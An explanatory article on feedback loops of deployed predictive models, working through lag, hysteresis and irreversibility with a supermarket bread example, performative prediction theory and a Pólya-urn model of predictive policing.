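# Irreversibility and hysteresis in the feedback loops of deployed predictive models

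## What does it mean for a model's effects to be hard to undo?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer program derives from past records to estimate something its user does not yet know, such as whether a borrower will repay or how many loaves a shop will sell tomorrow. Banks, police forces, hospitals, shops and social media companies base decisions on such models, and those decisions often change the people and events that the models are about. Later models then learn from records of the changed world, so a model can still have an influence after it is switched off. Sometimes this influence fades within days. Sometimes it persists until someone does much more than switch the model off, and in some cases no setting of the model will remove it.

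Suppose a supermarket uses a model to decide how much rye bread to order. One month the forecast is too low, so the shop orders too few loaves. The shelf is empty by noon, and later customers buy something else or go elsewhere. The till records only the loaves sold, so the sales records match the low forecast. When the shop refits the model on those records, the next forecast is low too. Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the people or data that it or its successor later predicts or learns from.

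Such loops can prevent the predicted outcome as well as bring it about. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. Predicting that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, while predicting that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Both are examples of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Much of the theory of performative prediction concerns whether repeated retraining converges.

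Now suppose the supermarket drops the model and goes back to ordering by hand. Whether rye bread sells as it did before depends on what kind of effect the model had.

### Four kinds of persistence

An effect shows lag if it outlasts its cause but fades without further action. Customers who gave up on rye bread may need some weeks to notice that the shelf is full again. An observer can recognise lag by comparing the shop with a holdout group, meaning people or places kept away from the model (here, branches that never used it), and waiting to see whether the gap closes without intervention. The wait can be long and discouraging. Researchers at the UW–Madison Center for Limnology (2024) simulated large cuts in the phosphorus that pollutes Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and concluded that a lake that shows no improvement may already be recovering.

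Path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on early events, not just present conditions. Suppose two branches open in similar neighbourhoods with the same model, but at one the delivery van breaks down in the first week, and the poor sales enter its records. If the branches still differ years later, with identical settings and similar customers, the breakdown has had a lasting effect. Establishing this requires evidence from many comparable branches, rather than the history of one, showing that early accidents occur at random and the resulting differences persist.

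Hysteresis is a more specific condition in which the same setting supports two stable states, so undoing a change takes a larger reversal than the change itself. A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance. To test for hysteresis, an experimenter raises the setting step by step and then lowers it again, pausing each time until the effect settles. If hysteresis is present, the effect jumps at one setting on the way up and drops back only at a lower one. A system that only lags shows a similar gap if the experimenter moves too quickly, but that gap shrinks as the pauses lengthen.

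A model's effect is irreversible if no setting of the model, including switching it off, restores the earlier state. Irreversibility would be supported by an effect that has levelled off well away from its starting point long after the model was switched off. No finite wait rules out a very slow recovery, so a claim of irreversibility also needs some explanation of what holds the effect in place. An effect that is irreversible in this sense may still be removed by some action other than changing the model.

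### A worked example

Let *u* be how heavily the shop uses the model, from 0 (off) to 1 (every bread order follows the forecast). Let *x* be the effect, in hundreds of regular rye-bread customers lost. While *x* is below 1, it equals *u*. Once *x* reaches 1, the bakery no longer finds daily delivery worthwhile and delivers only twice a week. The staler bread drives away a further *g* hundred customers, so *x* becomes *u* + *g*. Daily delivery resumes only if *x* falls below 1 again.

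The shop starts at *u* = 0.7, goes up to full use, and then retreats:

| Use of the model, *u* | Effect with *g* = 0 | Effect with *g* = 0.6 | Effect with *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (start) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 (return) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0 (off) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

With *g* = 0.6, going back to the old setting leaves the shop with 130 lost customers, where it used to have 70. The shop recovers only if *u* falls below 0.4, because only then is *u* + 0.6 less than 1. It must therefore cut *u* by more than 0.6 to undo the damage from an increase of 0.3, which is hysteresis. With *g* = 1.2, the damage is irreversible, because the shop still has 120 lost customers even after it switches the model off.

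The example is a stripped-down version of an equation that Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, used to describe lakes and deserts:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *bx* + *r f*(*x*)

Here *a* is the outside pressure, *b* the rate at which the effect decays, *r* the strength of the internal feedback, and *f* a function that rises from 0 to 1 around a threshold. Setting *a* = *u*, *b* = 1 and *r* = *g*, with a sudden switch at *x* = 1, gives the steady states of the bread example. The state *x* = *u* exists when *u* is below 1, and the state *x* = *u* + *g* exists when *u* is at least 1 − *g*. Between those limits both states exist, and which one the shop is in depends on its history. When *g* is 1 or more, the lower limit is zero or less, so switching off the outside pressure no longer returns the shop to the lower state.

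The equation also describes lag. With *g* = 0 and the model off, *x* shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−*t*</sup>, so the effect fades gradually to zero.

Whether the shop can undo the effect depends heavily on how abrupt the switch is. Scheffer and colleagues point out that two stable states are possible only if the steepest slope of *r f*(*x*) exceeds *b*. The gentler curve *x*²/(1 + *x*²) has a steepest slope of about 0.65, so if it replaces the sudden switch, *g* has to exceed roughly 1.5 before a second stable state can appear. Both *g* = 0.6 and *g* = 1.2 then only amplify the effect, and the shop can undo it by reversing its changes, so finding a self-reinforcing loop does not prove hysteresis.

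Another intervention can undo the effect even when changing the model's setting cannot. In the irreversible case, with the model off, a promotion that wins back slightly more than 20 customers brings the loss under one hundred. The bakery then resumes daily delivery, and the remaining customers gradually return without further effort.

### Hysteresis in economics and ecology

The word "hysteresis" comes from physics, where it describes iron that stays magnetised after the magnetising current stops. Economists apply it to decisions that are costly to reverse. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably. An idle firm has reason to wait because the price may fall soon after it enters, and an active firm has reason to stay because the price may recover soon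 after it leaves. The price that triggers entry is therefore higher than the variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and the price that triggers exit is lower than the variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost. If a unit costs 10 to make and the two interest charges come to 1 and 0.5 per unit, the firm enters only at some price above 11 and leaves only at some price below 9.5. At a price of 10, whether a firm is in the market depends on whether it was already there.

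Dixit's numerical solutions showed significant hysteresis even when the unrecoverable costs were small. This would help explain why some firms stay in business for long periods while running at a loss, a pattern Dixit (1992) describes in *Investment and Hysteresis*.

Switching costs and an uncertain future are enough for this argument to hold, even if the effect does not feed on itself. A supermarket that has dismissed its bread buyer is in a similar position. The manager might not choose the forecasting software if starting today, but may keep it because hiring and training a new buyer costs money.

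In ecology the usual mechanism is self-reinforcement. Water plants keep a shallow lake clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As fertiliser runs in, little seems to change until the water becomes too cloudy for the plants. Once they have gone, fish stir up the mud and eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, and the lake stays cloudy. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) tracked both the loss and the return of the plants in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Plants stopped dominating the lake in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and dominated again only after it fell below 0.10. Removing many of the fish for a time, the ecological counterpart of the bread promotion, can return such lakes to a lasting clear state if the nutrient level is not too high.

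Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, distinguish three kinds of lake. Some recover when the phosphorus inflow falls. Others are hysteretic and recover only if inflows stay extremely low for a long period. In the rest, no cut in phosphorus is enough without some additional intervention.

Researchers now dispute how common hysteretic lakes are. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging several years of data should separate them into a clear group and a cloudy group. The averages showed a single group. Among the 99 lakes with five years of records, nutrients explained about 71 per cent of the variation in algae in single years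 and 84 per cent in five-year means. These results seriously challenge the idea that shallow lakes are generally hysteretic. They are weaker evidence against hysteresis in Lake Veluwe, where researchers tracked the lake as nutrients rose and then fell, though a slow response could account for part of the gap there. For predictive models, whose records are often shorter than a lake's, a single before-and-after comparison is likewise weak evidence for two stable states.

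### Where a loop can close

In the bread example, the loop runs through sales records, customers and a supplier. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, classify loops more systematically. They distinguish five loops by what a decision changes, and they checked this classification against 27 papers on automated decisions.

A *sampling* loop changes which people the model is applied to. Speech assistants that misunderstand non-native speakers lose those users, and the new training data then come from native speakers. An *individual* loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. A *feature* loop changes a person's recorded attributes, as when repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score. An *outcome* loop changes the event the model was meant to predict. For example, a bank charges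 a higher interest rate to a borrower it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. In an *ML model* (machine learning model) loop, decisions determine which outcomes enter the training data. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and lenders see repayment only on the loans they make. Outcomes observed only for the cases a decision let through are called selective labels. Lending can contain all five loops at once.

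Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop in a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users left the platform if the system did not recommend the item to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed at about that size. In the individual loop, users whose initial interest was above one half became more interested and the others less, so a small initial difference could become a large one (path dependence). The feature loop corrected an initial underestimate of one group's interest as accurate observations came in. In the ML model loop, predictions for the less interested group stayed poor for a long time because the system rarely showed them the item, but chance recommendations slowly supplied the missing data and the error faded.

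None of these simulations turns the recommender off, so they show where a system settles while the recommender runs, but not whether the pattern would persist after it is removed.

### What a rollback would have to restore

A rollback means withdrawing a deployed model or returning to an earlier version. Restoring the earlier model is the easy part, provided someone kept a copy. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues that once further training has altered a neural network's shared parameters, no general procedure recovers the old behaviour without a saved copy or retraining. With a copy, the supermarket can reload last year's software and get last year's forecast from last year's inputs.

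The shop still has a year of sales records from half-empty shelves, and if it retrains the old software on them, the low forecasts will return. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) describes a related problem, in which organisations store a model's risk scores and classifications in their databases as though they were facts. A careful organisation can label and delete such entries, but it cannot recover outcomes that nobody observed, such as how much bread the shop would have sold from full shelves.

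People's behaviour and circumstances may also have changed. Shoppers form new habits, though these can revert. People may keep following accounts that a feed algorithm on a social network such as X showed them, even after the algorithm is turned off. A person who lost a home after a wrongful refusal of benefits does not get it back when the agency deletes the software. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, found that in most cases the owners did not reconsider or override past decisions.

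A model's effects can also persist in the practices of institutions and markets. The bakery has a new delivery schedule, the bread buyer has left, and a competitor may have opened a stall across the road. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) coined the title phrase of *The Algorithmic Imprint* to describe effects that remain after an organisation has removed an algorithm.

Records, habits and skills are forms of accumulated state, which builds up or wears away while a model is in use. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to look for it. The paper proves, for one class of financial-market models, that the tipping points into and out of AI use coincide unless something accumulates during that use and makes the alternative worse. In the paper, this happens because traders' own skills erode. The theorem covers only that class of models, and other slow-moving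 quantities, such as firms' balance sheets, can have the same effect elsewhere.

Because these things accumulate and decay at different rates, a rollback can reverse some effects sooner than others. The supermarket has its old forecasting software back the same day, but its customers return over some weeks. The bakery keeps to two deliveries until enough customers have come back.

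## Does repeated retraining settle down, and always in the same place?

Over many rounds of retraining, the forecasts in a feedback loop like the supermarket's may settle at one level, swing back and forth, or diverge. If they settle, the level may depend on where they began. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) began the mathematical study of these loops and found a condition under which retraining always ends at the same model.

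### How a model affects its own accuracy

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model: once someone deploys *θ*, the records follow a distribution *D*(*θ*). They call *D* the distribution map. A loss function, *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), gives the penalty for the model's error on a record *z*, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

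PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces, and retraining on those data gives the same model back.

A stable model may not be the one with the lowest error. In one version of the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2*θ*, while the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + *θ*. At *θ* = 0.25 the model predicts heads 75 per cent of the time and is right about that rate, so it is stable. Its average squared error is 0.1875. At *θ* = 1/3 the model predicts 83 per cent and heads come up only 77 per cent of the time, but the error falls slightly, to 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023),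 in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning, in which a model improves by fitting the data as they are.

### The condition for a single destination

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

The sensitivity, *ε*, is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

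The other two quantities describe the loss function. Fitting a model means finding the parameters at which the average slope of the loss is zero. The smoothness constant, *β*, is the most that the slope can change when a record changes by one unit, so it limits how much a shift in the data can move the average slope away from zero. Strong convexity, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a higher value limits how far the parameters must move to bring the slope back to zero. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

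Changing the deployed model by one unit therefore moves the next fitted model by at most *εβ*/*γ* units. When that ratio is below 1, any two starting models get closer together with every round of retraining. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)<sup>*k*</sup> times the original distance.

### One destination or two

Suppose the supermarket's model is a single number *m*, its forecast of the share of customers who will buy rye bread. The shop gives the bread shelf space in proportion to the forecast, and the share who then buy is *f*(*m*) = 0.3 + 0.5*m*. The 0.3 is demand that does not depend on the model, and 0.5*m* is the model's influence. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the next forecast to the mean of the last round's records, which is *f*(*m*). Squared error also makes *β* and *γ* equal, so the ratio equals the sensitivity, 0.5. Each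 round halves the forecast's distance from 0.6, the only forecast that retraining leaves unchanged.

Now suppose the shop uses a threshold. If the forecast is below 0.5, the bread goes on a bottom shelf at the back, where 10 per cent of customers buy it. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, the bread goes by the door, where 90 per cent buy it.

| Round | Proportional space, start at 0 | Proportional space, start at 1 | Threshold, start at 0.4 | Threshold, start at 0.6 |
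|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The threshold makes the loop path-dependent. Two shops with identical customers and rules end up with very different sales because their first forecasts fell on different sides of 0.5. The convergence condition fails here because the sensitivity has no upper limit. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to sales 80 percentage points apart. Retraining nevertheless settles after one round. When the condition fails, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge to one model, but the forecasts need not be erratic.

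A threshold that works in the opposite direction can prevent the loop from settling. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No forecast can come true, and retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, economists showed in the 1950s that at least one possible forecast will come true if outcomes respond to forecasts without jumps.

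Jumps are common in practice because institutions often act when a score crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Retraining can also have two possible end points without a jump. In *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021) analysed loops in which the starting model determines where retraining ends. In one of their examples, the probability of an outcome rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the forecast does, and forecasts of 0 and 1 are both stable. With the curve they chose, a forecast near 0.23 also reproduces itself, so it is performatively stable, but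 the slightest disturbance sends retraining away from it. Retraining that starts below this forecast leads to 0, and retraining that starts above it leads to 1. Performative stability is therefore a weaker property than stability under small disturbances.

### Redeploying the old model

All these examples assume, as Perdomo and colleagues require, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This matters a great deal for rollback. Under this assumption, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed.

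In the threshold shop, the manager can replace the current forecast of 0.9 with the old one of 0.4. The bread then returns to the bottom shelf, and 10 per cent of customers buy it in the next round. The intervening forecasts have no lasting effect. The theory doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that drivers may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them.

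The original theory assumes that no model's effect on the world outlasts the model. Sales stay at 0.9 only because retraining keeps producing a forecast of 0.9. The model is the loop's memory, and this alone can produce hysteresis if the shop leaves retraining on and tries to change sales by other means. Suppose a rival's promotion lowers the shop's sales by 45 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.45. The retrained forecast drops below the threshold, and the shop moves the bread to the back. Sales stay at 0.1 after the rival's promotion ends. To get the bread back by the door, the shop can run a promotion of its own that adds at least 40 points, or the manager can overwrite the forecast, which costs nothing.

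### A world that remembers

Customers usually have habits, and yesterday's behaviour affects today's. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the current model:

*d<sub>t</sub>* = Tr(*d*<sub>*t*−1</sub>; *θ<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* is the distribution of the data in round *t*, and Tr is a fixed rule called the transition map. The main assumption is that a one-unit change in the previous data, or in the model, can change the new data by at most *ε* units.

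If *ε* is below 1, each model that stays in place has exactly one limiting distribution, and the population approaches it from any starting point. This is because when two populations with different histories are under the same model, each round multiplies the gap between them by at most *ε*, so the gap shrinks toward zero. A population that was exposed to a bad model will therefore end up like one that was not, once both are under the old model. The bad model's effect shows lag but cannot show hysteresis or irreversibility, since both would require the two populations to stay apart under the same model.

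In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a fixed share of the old distribution carries over each round. If 80 per cent of a displacement carries over, about half remains after three rounds and about 11 per cent after ten. In another example, several groups learn of a new model one round apart, so with three groups the adjustment is complete after three rounds. This lag can still be unfair while it lasts. In a simulation based on credit records for 18,357 people, the best-informed group received about 2 per cent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds, after which the difference vanished.

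A rollback works in this theory because of the assumption that *ε* is below 1. The earlier bread example with *g* = 0.6 violates this assumption, because two shops with the same setting can stay in different states for ever. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way in practice to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity. Comparison with a holdout group can at least reveal a violation, if the gap between the groups stops closing once both have the same model.

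Repeated retraining can also end in different places even when each fixed model has only one limiting distribution. If the effects of earlier models persist, a rollback can fail because it is too short. Suppose that in the threshold shop, 80 per cent of the gap between sales and their limiting level remains after each round. Sales are at 0.9 when the manager restores the old forecast of 0.4, and they fall to 0.74, 0.61, 0.51 and 0.43 over the next four rounds. If the shop resumes retraining after three rounds, the new forecast is 0.51, the bread goes back by the door, and sales climb towards 0.9 again. If it waits for the fourth round, the new forecast is 0.43 and sales continue down to 0.1.

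Brown and colleagues need the stricter condition *ε*(1 + *β*/*γ*) < 1 for the retraining loop itself to always settle in the same place. With squared error, this means that *ε* must be below one half. They show with an example that the condition is necessary. When *ε* is 0.6 in that example, each retraining changes the model by 1.2 times as much as the last one did, and the forecasts grow without limit. The loop is still entirely reversible, because the data settle down if someone stops retraining and holds any one model fixed, and going back to the original model gradually restores the original data.

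### Settling down without weak feedback

Most convergence results require people to respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo dropped this requirement by changing what counts as settling down. They allow an institution to keep a collection of models and draw one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

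The mixture comes from any no-regret learning algorithm. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over *T* rounds minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight. The algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by *T*, shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Farina and Perdomo proved that drawing with equal probability from all the models such an algorithm has deployed gives a mixture that is stable up to an error of regret divided by *T*. The proof uses the known fact that the no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People who respond to a model, in whatever way, are a special case of that opponent.

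Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, is a no-regret method for squared error. In the example where no forecast can come true, retraining on only the latest round makes the forecast alternate forever. Retraining on the full history from a first forecast of 0 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. This sequence converges to 1/2, which is also the performatively optimal forecast in this example.

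Finding a stable mixture this way can take many deployments, which is a serious problem for a platform that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In a follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) sharply reduced the number of deployments, which now grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired accuracy. They also connected the mixture to the older theory by showing that if *εβ*/*γ* is at most 1, the institution can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. When the ratio is well above 1, researchers know of no generally efficient way to find one.

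These results are much more general about whether learning can settle down than about where it settles. If the threshold shop retrains on its full history, a start at 0.4 still leads to 0.1 and a start at 0.6 still leads to 0.9. The theorem also has a version for worlds with memory, where the data may depend in any way on every model ever deployed, including worlds that a model has permanently changed. In such a world the learner's average loss still comes to match that of the best fixed model on the data that actually occurred, but this does not imply that an earlier state can be recovered.

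### The signals that retraining favours

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that outcomes combine a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, with a response proportional to the model's prediction. The supermarket with proportional shelf space fits this description, with a stable signal of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.5. Retraining therefore settles at 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, as before.

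In this setting, three successive models are enough to calculate where retraining will settle. Suppose the first forecasts 0.3 and the next two forecast 0.45 and 0.525. The second change is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting half of 0.3 from 0.45 leaves the stable signal, 0.3. Retraining would therefore settle at 0.6, and the shop could use that forecast immediately. This calculation relies on the response staying the same throughout.

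Plain retraining fails when the feedback strength exceeds 1. Suppose a shop would sell 30 loaves of rye bread and 20 of white a day without the model's influence, and each loaf forecast adds 1.5 loaves to sales. Forecasts for both then grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions normally used to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty equal in weight to the squared error, the forecasts settle at 60 and 40 loaves. This matches the 3 to 2 ratio of sales without the model's influence, but the forecasts are far too low, since the shop would sell 120 loaves of rye at a forecast of 60. Rescaling the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the proportions, however strong the positive feedback.

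Hardt concludes that repeated retraining on an online platform will end up ranking items by quality, even if clicks reflect an item's position on the page by 90 per cent and its quality by only 10 per cent. This may be slow, since with those figures Hardt's bound on the error shrinks by a tenth each round and takes 22 rounds to fall by 90 per cent.

This result is reassuring about path dependence, because the first model's influence disappears. But it relies heavily on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose each forecast loaf adds 0.2 loaves to sales of rye but 0.6 to sales of white, perhaps because shoppers notice white bread more when it is plentiful. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback then gives 37.5 loaves for rye and 50 for white, so plain retraining reverses the order of the stable signals. The penalty used above would put rye ahead again, at 16.7 to 14.3. The threshold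 shop lies outside this family of models, since its sales do not respond in proportion to the forecast, and its first forecast has a permanent effect. Whether a real platform resembles Hardt's model or the threshold shop depends largely on how it turns scores into decisions.

### Stable does not mean good, or easy to leave

Performative risk measures prediction error, and a model can predict accurately even when the outcomes are ones nobody would choose. In the threshold shop, where each customer either buys or does not, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average squared error, 0.09. But the difference between them would matter a great deal to the bakery, and to everyone affected if the outcome were finding a job or recovering from an illness.

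Stable models can be poor even at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly convex. Without such conditions, a predictor can match the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest performative risk of any available model, as Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

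An organisation in this position may have no sign that anything is wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to doubt the model. An analyst can check stability with current data alone, by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes, but checking optimality requires knowing what would happen under models the organisation has never deployed. Trials on a subset of users may not supply that knowledge. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a worst case in which predictions come true in the sample a model learns from but are self-defeating in the wider population.

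Cautious experiments can also fail to reveal another stable state. The supermarket might start from a forecast of 0.9 and try 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6. Each time, the bread stays by the door, 90 per cent of customers buy it, and retraining restores the old forecast. The manager could reasonably conclude that sales do not depend on the forecast. Only a trial below 0.5 would reveal the other stable state. If 80 per cent of any displacement survives each round, a trial at 0.4 has to last four rounds for the shop to stay in that state.

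## Does predictive policing keep sending officers back to the same places?

In place-based predictive policing, a police department uses past crime records to forecast where crime is most likely to happen next, and sends patrols there. PredPol, an early American vendor, divided cities into boxes 500 feet across and flagged the riskiest ones for each shift. Officers on patrol add to the records used for the next forecasts. If officers find more crime in a place simply because they spend more time there, the forecasts could keep sending them back whatever the true level of crime.

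How strongly predictive policing can keep sending officers back to the same places depends on who supplies the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where officers go.

### Two areas with the same crime rate

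In a simple model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn represents the crime record and holds one ball for each past incident, marked A or B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area marked on it, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball with the same mark. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either area. Patrols ought to end up evenly split. A's share of the balls, which is also its chance of a patrol, does settle down in the long run, but the level is a random draw from a beta distribution. The density of that distribution at a share *x* is proportional to

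*x*<sup>*n*<sub>A</sub>−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*n*<sub>B</sub>−1</sup>

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of balls at the start. The average of the draws equals A's starting share, and the spread shrinks as the starting record gets longer. With one ball of each kind, every long-run share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. With a long record, chance matters much less and the starting split matters more. Ensign and colleagues took 609 and 379 past incidents from the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. If crime were equal in both, the first would still end up with about 62 per cent of patrols, give or take 3 points.

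The loop is path dependent, but it is not hysteretic because the split of patrols has no stable state to return to. Police discover crime in each area in proportion to the patrols it already receives, so the loop neither pushes the split towards one half nor restores it after a change. If the department patrolled evenly for a few months, the split would move part of the way towards one half and stay near its new level.

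### One extra crime per hundred visits

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want to patrol each area in proportion to its crime, which would give A 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6 per cent. In the urn, A's share instead falls towards zero. This is a runaway, in which a small difference grows until one area gets nearly all the patrols. It isn't path dependence, because the end point is the same from any starting record that contains both kinds of ball.

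The proof covers only the limit, and patrols approach it very slowly when crime rates are this close. Leaving chance aside, whenever A's record grows by a factor *k*, B's grows by a factor *k*<sup>1.1</sup>, because the ratio of the crime rates is 1.1. Starting from 1,000 incidents split evenly, B reaches 60 per cent of patrols only when the record holds about 72,000 incidents. To reach 90 per cent, the record must grow by a factor of 17 billion. If B had twice as much crime as A, a factor of 45 would be enough. So the runaway is a practical concern mainly where crime rates differ a good deal, or where the department discards old records, as discussed below.

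### Adding residents' reports

Let *w* be the weight that the record gives to reports, leaving 1 − *w* for discoveries. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in A and B, and assume for now that both reports and discoveries reflect those rates accurately. If A receives a share *x* of patrols, the record gains on an average day

(1 − *w*)*ax* + *wa* in A, and (1 − *w*)*b*(1 − *x*) + *wb* in B.

The split stops moving when A's share of the new entries equals *x*. Solving for *x* gives Ensign and colleagues' formula:

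*x*\* = *ν* − √(*ν*² − *wa*/*Δ*), with *Δ* = (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*) and *ν* = 1/2 + *w*(*a* + *b*)/(2*Δ*)

For rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weights, *Δ* is 0.005, *ν* is 11 and *wa*/*Δ* is 10. A's share is then 11 − √111, or 46.4 per cent, close to the correct 47.6 per cent. If reports carry only 5 per cent of the weight, A's share drops to about 29 per cent.

The equation behind the formula has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, so both cases have a single, recoverable outcome. The split may be badly wrong, but it doesn't depend on the starting record. Even a small weight on reports prevents B's share from reaching 100%.

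That reassurance depends on residents reporting crime equally often everywhere. Suppose A and B have the same crime rate but A's residents report half as many of their crimes. The urn then settles with A at one third of the patrols, however small the weight on reports. Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation of Bogotá, described in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). They generated artificial crimes, then removed some to match each district's rates of victimisation and reporting. Two quite different forecasting methods flagged too few places in districts where victims rarely reported crimes. The simulation included no patrols, so this bias can arise without a feedback loop, and breaking the loop would not remove it.

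### Correcting the input

To correct for discovered crime, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball whenever the officer finds something, and record the incident only if that ball is marked for the other area. If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, the department records one in ten of its discoveries in A and nine in ten of those in B. With the rates above, an average day adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0090 balls for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.0099 for B. This 10 to 11 ratio matches the ratio of the rates, so A's share of the balls settles at 47.6 per cent wherever it starts.

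| Records the forecast uses | Crime rates in A and B | A's long-run share of patrols | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries only | 10% and 10% | random, centred on A's starting share | path dependence |
| Discoveries only | 10% and 11% | 0% | runaway |
| Reports with 5% of the weight | 10% and 11% | 29.0% | single, recoverable |
| Reports with 50% of the weight | 10% and 11% | 46.4% | single, recoverable |
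| Discoveries only, corrected | 10% and 11% | 47.6% | single, recoverable |

The correction changes only the input, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. When the record also contains reports, the department filters only the discoveries and gives full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

At a 90/10 split, the method discards about 81 per cent of all discoveries. A department could instead keep them all and give each a weight inversely proportional to its area's share of patrols. Either way, officers must visit both areas sometimes, and they must discover crime at rates that reflect how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work without this last assumption.

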